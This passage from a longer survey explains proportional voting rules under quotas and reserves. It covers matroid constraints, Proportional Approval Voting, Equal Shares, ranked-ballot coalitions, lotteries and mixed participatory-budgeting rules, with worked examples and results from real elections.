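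Quotas on two independent attributes can violate the property. Suppose a committee can have at most one woman and at most one resident of the old town. A woman from the old town forms a feasible set of one. A woman from the new town and a man from the old town form a feasible set of two, but neither of them can be added to the first set without exceeding a limit. The German Greens' gender floor therefore fits the theory when it is the only quota, but the World Athletics Council's rules do not, because they combine floors for each gender with a limit of one member per country.

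Budgets with unequal costs are not matroids either. With a budget of 100, a city can fund a hall for 100 or two playgrounds for 50 each. The hall is the smaller set, but adding either playground to it would exceed the budget.

### Proportional Approval Voting under matroid constraints

Masařík and colleagues prove that Proportional Approval Voting satisfies EJR under every matroid constraint if it chooses the highest-scoring feasible committee. For any constraint that isn't a matroid, they construct ballots on which the rule fails even Base EJR. The same holds for Phragmén's sequential rule and PJR, if the rule is modified to remove candidates as soon as they no longer fit the constraint.

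The proof for Proportional Approval Voting relies on replacing winners one at a time. Let W be the highest-scoring feasible committee, and suppose that every member of a group S approves fewer than ℓ winners. We need to show that S does not deserve ℓ candidates. To keep the argument short, we assume that no winner has the approval of every member of S.

1. Call a winner replaceable if a losing candidate approved by all of S could take that winner's seat without breaking a quota. Let R be the set of replaceable winners and r their number. Make the r replacements separately, starting from W each time.
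2. A voter outside S who approves x winners loses 1/x points whenever one of them goes. Over all r replacements, this voter loses at most 1 point.
3. A member of S who approves x winners loses nothing when one of them goes, because the newcomer makes up for the loss. Each of the other replacements, of which there are at least r − x, adds 1/(x+1) points. Since x + 1 is at most ℓ, the member gains at least (r − x)/(x + 1) = (r + 1)/(x + 1) − 1 ≥ (r + 1)/ℓ − 1.
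4. No replacement can raise the score, because W already has the highest. Adding up the gains and losses of all n voters therefore gives |S|·(r + 1)/ℓ ≤ n.
5. Remove ℓ − 1 candidates from R, or all of them if there are fewer, and call the rest T. By step 4, T has at most ℓ·(n − |S|)/|S| members, so S is not large enough to override it.
6. S cannot add ℓ of its candidates to T either. If it could, the resulting set would be larger than R, and by the matroid property one of S's candidates could join R. We could then add winners from W until the committee was full again. This would replace a single winner outside R, but R already contains every replaceable winner. If R is the whole of W, the newcomer would be an additional member, which would raise the score.

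S therefore has no answer to T and does not deserve ℓ candidates.

Steps 4 and 6 require only that no single replacement raises the score. An organiser can therefore start with any full feasible committee and make replacements that raise the score until no single replacement would raise it. This avoids the NP-hard search for the best committee, and Masařík and colleagues note that the proportionality guarantee still holds.

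Without a matroid, Proportional Approval Voting can violate Base EJR, as the example of the hall and the playgrounds shows. Suppose 51 voters approve only the hall and 49 approve both playgrounds. Proportional Approval Voting funds the playgrounds, which score 49 × 1.5 = 73.5 points, compared with 51 for the hall. Base EJR requires the hall, because funding even one playground rules out the hall, and 51 percent of the voters is a large enough group to decide between those two projects.

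Base EJR is questionable here because it counts projects and ignores what they cost. It lets 51 percent of the voters spend the whole budget. Masařík and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which a group S that wants projects costing α can override a set T if

|S|/n > α/(cost(T) + α)

The hall's supporters now want 100 of the 150 in dispute, but they are only 51 percent of the voters, and 0.51 is less than 100/150. The other 49 voters can override the hall to claim one playground, which would cost 50, because 0.49 is more than 50/150. The weighted axiom therefore requires a playground, which rules out the hall.

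Phragmén's rule can fail the weighted version of PJR, but it still gives a partial guarantee under any constraints. If a group S of the n voters deserves β projects, the rule funds at least β·(n − |S|)/n (rounded down) of the projects that at least one member approves. A group with 10 percent of the voters that deserves ten projects would get at least nine. The guarantee is much weaker for large groups.

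### Numerical ballots and Equal Shares

Masařík and colleagues could not say how to extend the Method of Equal Shares to elections with quotas. The method depends on how candidates' prices compare with voters' budgets. If prices are too high, groups can't afford the candidates they deserve, and if they are too low, the quotas prevent voters from spending all their money.

Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, solves this by raising the voters' allowance in stages. The rule also accepts numerical ballots, on which voters state how much each candidate or project is worth to them. It works like this:

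1. Find the largest equal allowance at which the purchases voters would make still respect all constraints.
2. Make these purchases.
3. Remove every candidate who no longer fits.
4. Raise the allowance and repeat until no candidates remain.

Sometimes no one can buy anything at the largest permitted allowance, but a slightly larger one would lead to purchases that together break a quota. The rule then makes as many of those purchases as the quotas allow.

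Voters don't necessarily spend everything they can on the first affordable candidate, since a better one may become affordable later. A parameter κ between 0 and 1 controls how freely they spend. Suppose a group makes up a fraction γ of the electorate and has a claim to candidates worth α to its members, and let u be the highest value any voter gives a candidate. The rule guarantees the group a total value of at least

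(α·(1 − γ) − u)/(1 + κ)

This is a PJR-style guarantee, so it counts each winner at the value given by the group member who likes that winner most. If no candidate is worth more than 10 to anyone, a group of 20 percent with a claim worth 50 would get at least 30 with κ = 0 and at least 15 with κ = 1.

Skowron also introduces PropRank, a rule under which voters earn money gradually, as in Phragmén's rule. With approval ballots, the two rules are identical. PropRank guarantees the group's members an average value of at least (α·(1 − γ) − u)/2, or 15 in the example. It can also rank all the candidates so that each initial part of the ranking is roughly proportional.

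The theory favours κ = 0, but in experiments on more than 1,300 real participatory budgeting votes, PropRank performed significantly better with κ = 1. Results were disproportionate mainly because voters often ended with a lot of unspent money, which they had saved for projects that the city could no longer fund. Skowron therefore recommends κ = 1 and proposes restarting the calculation whenever a project drops out, so that voters no longer save for it.

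Checking whether an outcome satisfies EJR is computationally hard, even without quotas. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends EJR+, an axiom that is easier to check, to numerical ballots, but only for elections whose sole constraint is the budget.

### Ranked ballots

Many elections with quotas use ranked ballots. An organiser might compute a proportional ranking first and then go down the list, skipping anyone who no longer fits. Kwacz and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose four regions each elect one person, parties A and B each have a candidate in every region, and all voters vote in all four contests. Of every 100 voters, 51 rank the candidates A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4, and the other 49 rank B's four candidates first, in the same regional order.

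A proportional ranking alternates between the parties, starting A1, B1, A2, B2. The organiser goes down the list, electing A1 and A2 but having to skip B1 and B2. Party A wins all four seats, and nearly half the voters get nobody from their party.

Kwacz and colleagues instead apply the quotas while the count is in progress. Their Solid Coalition Refinement rule looks for solid coalitions, which are groups of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in whatever order. The strength of a coalition's claim is

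number of voters / (acceptable winners so far + 1)

A winner is acceptable if at least one member of the coalition ranks them no lower than some candidate in the coalition's set. The rule takes the coalition with the strongest claim among those that still have a candidate who can win. It then looks for the strongest claim within that coalition's set of candidates, and continues until only one possible winner is left. In the example, the count goes as follows:

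| Seat | Claim of the 51 | Claim of the 49 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 49 | A1 |
| Second | 25.5 | 49 | B2 |
| Third | 25.5 | 24.5 | A3 |
| Fourth | 17 | 24.5 | B4 |

Each party wins two seats. B1 had already dropped out when the 49 voters received their first seat, so it went to B2.

Kwacz and colleagues define proportionality for ranked ballots with the same inequality as in EJR, but the group S must be a solid coalition. If S deserves ℓ candidates, at least ℓ winners must be acceptable to it. This is closer to PJR than to EJR because different members may find different winners acceptable. Their rule satisfies this axiom under all matroid constraints, but under every other kind of constraint it fails on some ballots.

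The rule is fast to compute if voters rank candidates without ties. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, it was about as fair as the single transferable vote on several measures, and its committees averaged 97 percent of the highest possible Borda score. These elections had no quotas, so the results don't show how well the rule performs with them.

It is less suitable for approval ballots. Even without quotas, in some elections for 100 seats, a group agrees on enough candidates to claim ℓ seats, but none of its members approves more than ℓ/9 winners. The outcome may also not be Pareto optimal. For approval ballots, Kwacz and colleagues recommend Equal Shares, Proportional Approval Voting or Phragmén's rule.

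### Lotteries

None of these axioms can settle an even split such as the one between Adam and Boris, but a lottery can give each a fair chance. In larger elections, it is hard to make both the chances and every committee the lottery could choose fair. Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026) study this problem in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* for electorates whose preferences roughly follow a line, for example from left to right. "Structured" refers to these preferences, and the paper doesn't include quotas on who can win.

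Their method starts by giving each candidate a probability of winning, so that the probabilities add up to the number of seats k. It then uses systematic rounding, a technique from statistics:

1. Place the candidates side by side along a line from 0 to k. The length of each candidate's segment is their probability of winning.
2. Draw a random number θ between 0 and 1.
3. Elect the candidates whose segments contain θ, θ + 1, θ + 2 and so on.

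Neighbouring candidates with a combined probability of 2.4 therefore always win two or three seats between them. Avramidis and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing the committee from these probabilities always gives every set of neighbours its expected number of seats, rounded up or down.

The same property can preserve a quota if the members of each labelled group are next to each other on the line. The club could give Adam and Boris a probability of one half each and a woman a probability of 1. Adam's segment then runs from 0 to 0.5, Boris's from 0.5 to 1, and the woman's from 1 to 2. Every draw elects the woman and one of the two men.

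Avramidis and colleagues prove that with numerical ballots, if a lottery's probabilities are in the core, it may be impossible for every committee in the lottery to satisfy JR, even when all preferences follow a line. Systematic rounding can still ensure that every committee drawn is in the core up to one candidate if the probabilities come from a Lindahl equilibrium, a market-like solution in which voters pay personal prices for shared goods. Such probabilities are themselves in the core. With approval ballots and preferences that follow a line, every committee drawn this way is in the core exactly and also satisfies EJR+.

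An organiser who wants every committee to satisfy JR and PJR exactly must accept a weaker guarantee for the probabilities. For example, it is enough to consider only objections in which every member of a group would at least double their expected satisfaction, or to let an objecting group use only half its share of the seats. Avramidis and colleagues prove that any smaller relaxation of this kind would make JR impossible to guarantee in some elections.

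## Reserving part of the budget and spending the rest proportionally

A city can combine a floor with a proportional rule without changing the definition of a claim. It sets aside a reserve, funds the protected projects first, and spends the rest of the budget with the Method of Equal Shares. This is easy to explain, but it leaves less money for everyone else. The city also has to decide whether voters who benefit from the reserve still get a full share of what remains.

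Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026) provide a theory for such procedures in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*. A mixed voting rule is a sequence of rules that each spend part of the budget. A later rule can add projects but cannot remove any, and it gets the money that earlier rules left unspent. For example, the greedy rule might spend 60 percent of the budget and Equal Shares the other 40 percent. The idea comes from parliamentary elections in Germany and Scotland, where districts elect some members directly and additional seats bring the parties closer to their proportional shares.

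The framework also covers projects a city must include, such as ongoing or legally required work. Baychkov and colleagues do not discuss reserves for minorities, but their main guarantees hold for any set of projects funded beforehand, whatever the reason for choosing them.

With a reserve for a labelled group of projects, the procedure could work like this:

1. Go through the labelled projects in order of votes and fund each one that still fits into the reserve.
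2. Add any unspent part of the reserve to the rest of the budget.
3. Divide this money among the voters and run Equal Shares on the unfunded projects.
4. Spend what is left with another rule, such as the greedy rule.

A reserve of this kind is weaker than a spending floor. In the earlier example of a town with a sign costing 1 and a ramp costing 20, a floor of 15 forced the town to build the ramp. A reserve of 15 would pay only for the sign, and the remaining 14 would return to the general budget.

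### The cost to other groups

Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100, and the town reserves 20 for accessibility. The voters form three groups:

| Group | Voters | Projects they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20 | Four accessibility projects at 10 each |
| Cyclists | 25 | A cycle path that costs 22 |
| Other residents | 55 | Ten local projects at 10 each |

Without a reserve, Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1. The minority buys two accessibility projects, the cyclists buy the path, and the other residents buy five local projects.

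With the reserve, the town funds two accessibility projects first and has 80 left, or 0.8 per voter. The cyclists have 20 instead of 25, which is not enough for the path. The minority has 16 and buys a third accessibility project, and the other residents have 44 and buy four local projects. If the town spends the remaining 30 on the projects with the most votes, it funds three more local projects. The cyclists get nothing, although they are a quarter of the voters and their share of the full budget would have paid for the path.

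The outcome is still proportional for a smaller budget. Let α be the fraction of the budget b that remains after the town has paid for the reserved projects, here 0.8. Baychkov and colleagues measure a voter's satisfaction by the cost of the funded projects that the voter approves, and use an axiom called EJR+ up to any project. For every group S of the n voters, and every unfunded project p that all of S approves, at least one member i of S must satisfy

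(cost of funded projects that i approves) + cost(p) > α·(|S|/n)·b

With α = 1, this is the ordinary axiom for the full budget. For the cyclists, the left-hand side is 22. With the full budget, the right-hand side is 25, so leaving out the path violates the axiom. With α = 0.8, the right-hand side is 20, so the cyclists have no claim to the path under the axiom.

The same applies to committees. If 100 voters elect ten people and two of the seats are reserved, a group needs 12.5 voters instead of 10 for each seat it claims.

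The town can always achieve this reduced guarantee by running Equal Shares as if 80 were the whole budget and then adding the reserved projects. Extra projects never lower anyone's satisfaction, so they cannot create a new violation.

No rule can guarantee more than this for every set of ballots and every choice of reserved projects. Suppose the town spends its reserve of 20 on a project nobody approves, and all 100 voters approve the same ten other projects, which cost 9 each. The remaining 80 pays for only eight of them, which cost 72 in total. A guarantee for a budget of 90 would require some voter's approved projects to cost more than 90 in total once a ninth is added, but nine cost only 81. The same argument rules out a guarantee for any budget above 80 if the projects are cheap enough. Baychkov and colleagues show that the argument also works if one voter in a large electorate approves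 the reserved project.

The reserve in this example is a pure loss to the voters. If many voters approve the reserved projects, the town can give a better guarantee by taking account of what these voters have already received.

### Whether to charge for reserved projects

In the example with the cyclists, the minority gets 20 from the reserve and then a fifth of the remaining 80, which is another 16. It therefore controls 36 percent of the budget with 20 percent of the votes.

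The town could instead charge the full cost of the two reserved projects to their supporters. Each of the 20 minority voters would then have spent their entire share of 1. The other 80 voters would still have 1 each, which together is enough to fund the path and five local projects. The outcome would be the same without a reserve, so the reserve would no longer help the minority.

More generally, suppose the minority makes up a fraction s of the voters, the town reserves a fraction r of its budget, and only the minority approves the reserved projects. The part of the budget that the minority controls or receives is then

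- r + s·(1 − r) if the town charges nothing
- r or s, whichever is larger, if it charges the full cost

Full charging therefore makes the reserve a minimum that matters only when it exceeds the group's proportional share. A minority of 10 percent would still gain from a reserve of 20 percent, since it would receive 20 percent of the budget instead of 10. Without a charge, it would control 28 percent. A reserve can also help a group whose share is large but too small to fund a particular project. In an earlier example, the 15 voters who wanted a ramp costing 20 could not have bought it themselves, so they would benefit even if the town then charged them their entire share.

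Schools that reserve places for a group of applicants face a similar choice. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) compares filling the reserved places before the open ones with filling them after. If a school fills the reserved places first, they go to the group's highest-scoring members, some of whom would have won open places anyway. The rest of the group then faces harsher competition for the open places, and in the worst case the group gains nothing from the reserve. If the school fills the open places first, the group gets the reserved places in addition to any open places it wins.

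The order in which reserved and open seats are filled can change who wins. Suppose a committee has four seats, two of them reserved for women, and that two men have 90 and 80 approvals and three women have 85, 75 and 40. Filling the reserved seats first elects the women with 85 and 75 and then both men, the same four people who would win without a reserve. Filling the open seats first elects the man with 90 and the woman with 85, and the reserved seats then go to the other two women.

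The order in which seats are filled can undermine a reserve policy without anyone noticing. Boston's public schools reserved seats for children from each school's walk zone, and *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) found that changing this order had about as much effect as changing the number of reserved seats. The order Boston used had unintentionally weakened the reserve, and the city abolished the walk-zone reserves once this became clear.

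In a budget vote, charging in full is like filling the reserved places first, and charging nothing is like filling them last. If the town in the example ran Equal Shares on 80 and then spent the reserve, the minority would again get three projects.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the reserve. A town that only wants to make sure accessibility receives at least 20 has no reason to give accessibility supporters a second benefit. If the reserve is meant to make up for past neglect, charging the neglected group for it defeats that purpose, at least when the reserve is no larger than the group's own share. But if the town doesn't charge the group, it has to justify the loss of the cycle path.

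If charges are based on ballots, everyone who approves a reserved project pays for it, whether or not they belong to the minority. A minority voter who doesn't approve the ramp pays nothing for it, while an outsider who approves it pays the same as a wheelchair user. Charging this way also gives voters a reason to leave a project off their ballot if they expect the reserve to fund it without their vote.

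Instead of reserving projects, the town could give minority voters more money, like the weighted ballots described earlier. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* suggests larger initial allowances for voters in low-turnout districts if a city wants to allocate money by population. In the example, dividing the 20 equally among the minority voters would give each of them 1.8, while everyone else would have 0.8. The minority could again buy three accessibility projects, and the cyclists would be no better off than with an uncharged reserve.

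### Four ways to adjust voters' money

Baychkov and colleagues compare four methods of accounting for projects that the city has already funded. Each method first assigns every voter a payment for these projects. It then divides the remaining money into voter allowances so that the lowest total of payment plus allowance is as high as possible. Voters who have paid little therefore receive money first, and those who have paid a lot may receive none.

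The methods differ in how they calculate the payments:

- Null charges nothing, so every voter gets the same allowance.
- Equal-Split divides the cost of each funded project equally among its supporters.
- MES-Style, named after the Method of Equal Shares, starts by giving everyone an equal share of the whole budget and lets the supporters buy the projects one after another. If they run out of money, it ignores the rest of the cost.
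- Value-Based divides costs as Equal-Split does, but limits what supporters pay for projects with few votes.

The Value-Based method bases its limit on the most popular unfunded project that the city could have afforded after paying for any earlier choices with at least as many supporters. Let v* be the number of people who approve this project. If a reserved project has v supporters and v is less than v*, its supporters pay only v/v* of its cost, so each pays the same as if it had v* supporters.

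In the example, v* is 55, the number of votes for each local project. The 20 minority voters therefore pay 20/55 of the cost of the two reserved projects, or about 7.3 of the 20. The four methods lead to these allowances:

| Method | Paid by each minority voter | Left for each minority voter | Left for each other voter | Cyclists' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20.0 |
| Value-Based | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 21.8 |
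| Equal-Split | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25.0 |
| MES-Style | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25.0 |

With the Value-Based method, the cyclists are 0.2 short of the price of the path, while the minority can still buy a third project. With the last two methods, the cyclists can afford the path and the minority gets only the two reserved projects.

Baychkov and colleagues base their guarantees on the minimum voter budget share. This is the smallest sum of any one voter's payment and allowance, divided by an equal share of the full budget. It is 0.80, 0.87, 1 and 1 for the four methods in the example. A high value alone does not make the outcome proportional, because a voter may have paid far too much for a project that few people wanted.

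| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Null | EJR+ up to any project, for a budget α times as large |
| Value-Based | EJR+ up to any project, for the budget multiplied by the minimum voter budget share |
| Equal-Split | The same kind of guarantee up to any two projects, but only if the greedy rule chose the earlier projects |
| MES-Style | None |

The Value-Based method always has a higher minimum voter budget share than Null if the city has already funded something, so it is the only one of the four that improves on the basic guarantee for every choice of earlier projects. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the improvement depends on who approves those projects and is close to zero if hardly anyone does.

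Equal-Split can fail badly because some voters may pay a lot for little benefit. Suppose a city with 100 voters and a budget of 100 first funds 50 projects that cost 1 each, and each project has a different voter as its only supporter. Under Equal-Split, these 50 voters have used up their shares. The other 50 voters still have 1 each and buy a hall for 50. A park that costs 10 then goes unfunded even though all of the first 50 voters approve it, and they would have a claim to 25 even if the budget were half as large.

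The Value-Based method would charge each voter in the first half only 0.02, because both the park and the hall have 50 supporters. Those voters would have 24.5 left in total, enough to buy the park. The proof of the guarantee relies on this limit to extend the earlier argument about prices under Equal Shares to the projects funded beforehand.

MES-Style can fail even after the greedy rule. In one of the paper's examples, the city has funded 50 projects that cost 1 each. Every project has 40 supporters, of whom 39 are the same people each time. These 39 run out of money after 40 projects, so the one remaining supporter of each of the last ten has to pay the full price, 40 times what each supporter of an earlier project paid.

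The guarantee for Equal-Split usually does not apply to minority reserves, because it requires the first rule to consider all projects in order of popularity, and a reserve skips more popular projects that lack the label. A town that wants a guarantee therefore has to choose between Null and Value-Based. Value-Based protects other groups better, but it recovers only a small part of the reserved projects' cost if those projects have few supporters.

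### Experiments on real votes

Baychkov and colleagues tested mixed rules on 313 real elections with at least 20 projects from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting ballots. They used the greedy rule to spend a share of the budget, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. They then applied Equal Shares to the rest and used the greedy rule again to spend any money left over.

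The researchers measured welfare by multiplying the cost of each funded project by its number of supporters, adding up the results, and comparing the total with the highest possible one. They measured proportionality by checking whether the outcome satisfied EJR+ up to any project and finding the largest budget, relative to the real one, at which the outcome would still satisfy it.

Violations became noticeably more common only when the greedy rule had at least 80 percent of the budget. Giving it 60 to 90 percent produced the best combinations of welfare and proportionality. When it had at least 50 percent, the three methods that charge voters did better than Null on both measures. MES-Style did slightly better than the other two, but Baychkov and colleagues prefer Value-Based because it has a guarantee and performs almost as well.

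These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The greedy rule alone already satisfied the axiom in most of the votes, and on average the mixed rules satisfied it for budgets between 1.5 and 2.9 times the real one. Splitting the budget also made outcomes more proportional by itself. Running the greedy rule twice, each time with part of the money, had this effect even though neither stage adjusted for who had already got something. The most expensive projects exceeded the first stage's budget, and the cheaper ones may have spread the benefits more widely.

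Equal Shares also left much of its money unspent. One remedy is to raise the voters' allowances step by step until no other project fits into the budget or the next step would overspend it. The table gives the part of the whole budget that Equal Shares spent:

| First share for the greedy rule | Ordinary allowances | Raised allowances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 95% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | Under 1% | 8% |

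Raising the allowances improved the available combinations of welfare and proportionality. If the town charges nothing for the reserved projects but raises everyone's allowance from 0.80 to 0.88, the cyclists have exactly 22 and can buy the path. The minority still buys a third project and the other residents buy four. The total cost is 92, and no other project fits. The rule for leftover money therefore determines whether this reserve makes the cyclists lose their project or the other residents lose one of theirs.

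Dividing the budget works less well in votes with few projects. In votes with fewer than ten, the most expensive project cost 71 percent of the budget on average, compared with 44 percent in votes with at least 20. A rule that can spend only half the budget cannot fund such a project. Baychkov and colleagues reduced this problem by stopping the greedy rule at the first project it could not afford and passing the remaining money to Equal Shares. A minority reserve could stop in the same way, but then a single expensive project at the top of the list might prevent it from funding anything.

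### What the data show about labelled minorities

None of these experiments reserved money for a labelled group. The projects funded first were the most popular in the whole vote, nearly the opposite of a minority reserve, and this difference affects the guarantees. When the greedy rule spent half the budget, the minimum voter budget share averaged 0.50 under Null but 0.92 under Value-Based, because most voters had already received something they approved. By contrast, if the town in the example reserved half its budget for projects that only the 20 minority voters approve, the other 80 would have 50 between them, or 0.625 each, even if the town charged the minority in full. The reported measures are also averages over whole elections and do not show whether any particular minority gained or lost.

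Other research has compared labelled projects in real votes, but without a reserve. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, used 345 votes from Pabulib in which each project has labels for the people it is meant to benefit. They calculated how many of the proposed projects for each group would win under the greedy rule and under Equal Shares:

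| Intended beneficiaries | Proposed projects | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 4,266 | 28.3% | 61.9% |
| Older people | 6,239 | 33.8% | 65.7% |
| Adults | 7,656 | 35.3% | 66.6% |
| Families with children | 2,625 | 47.6% | 66.0% |

Projects for disabled people had the lowest success rate under both rules, but they trailed projects for families by 19 percentage points under the greedy rule and by 4 under Equal Shares. A reserve might therefore have less to correct under Equal Shares. However, the percentages count projects rather than money, and Equal Shares tends to fund more of the cheaper ones. A project can also have several labels, so one marked as benefiting disabled people may have been intended mainly for others. Nearly all the votes that supplied the ballots used the greedy rule, and people might propose or support different projects if they knew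 the city would use another method.

Results for project categories support the same conclusion. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* compares each category's share of the votes with its share of spending in Warsaw's district elections. In the district of Bielany in 2020, education projects received 33 percent of the votes. The greedy rule spent 5 percent of the money on them, while Equal Shares would have spent 26 percent. Across all the elections studied, spending was closer to the vote shares under Equal Shares than under the greedy rule in 93 percent of districts. These figures describe popular categories, though, and provide little evidence about projects with too few supporters to have a claim to funding.

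Researchers could test a minority reserve with similar data. *Pabulib* (2020) describes a file format with optional fields for a project's category and intended beneficiaries, and for voters' age and sex. They could reserve money for projects aimed at older people, for example, and compare older and younger voters' satisfaction under each way of charging for those projects. Testing a reserve for an ethnic minority or for disabled voters would require voter data that cities may not collect.
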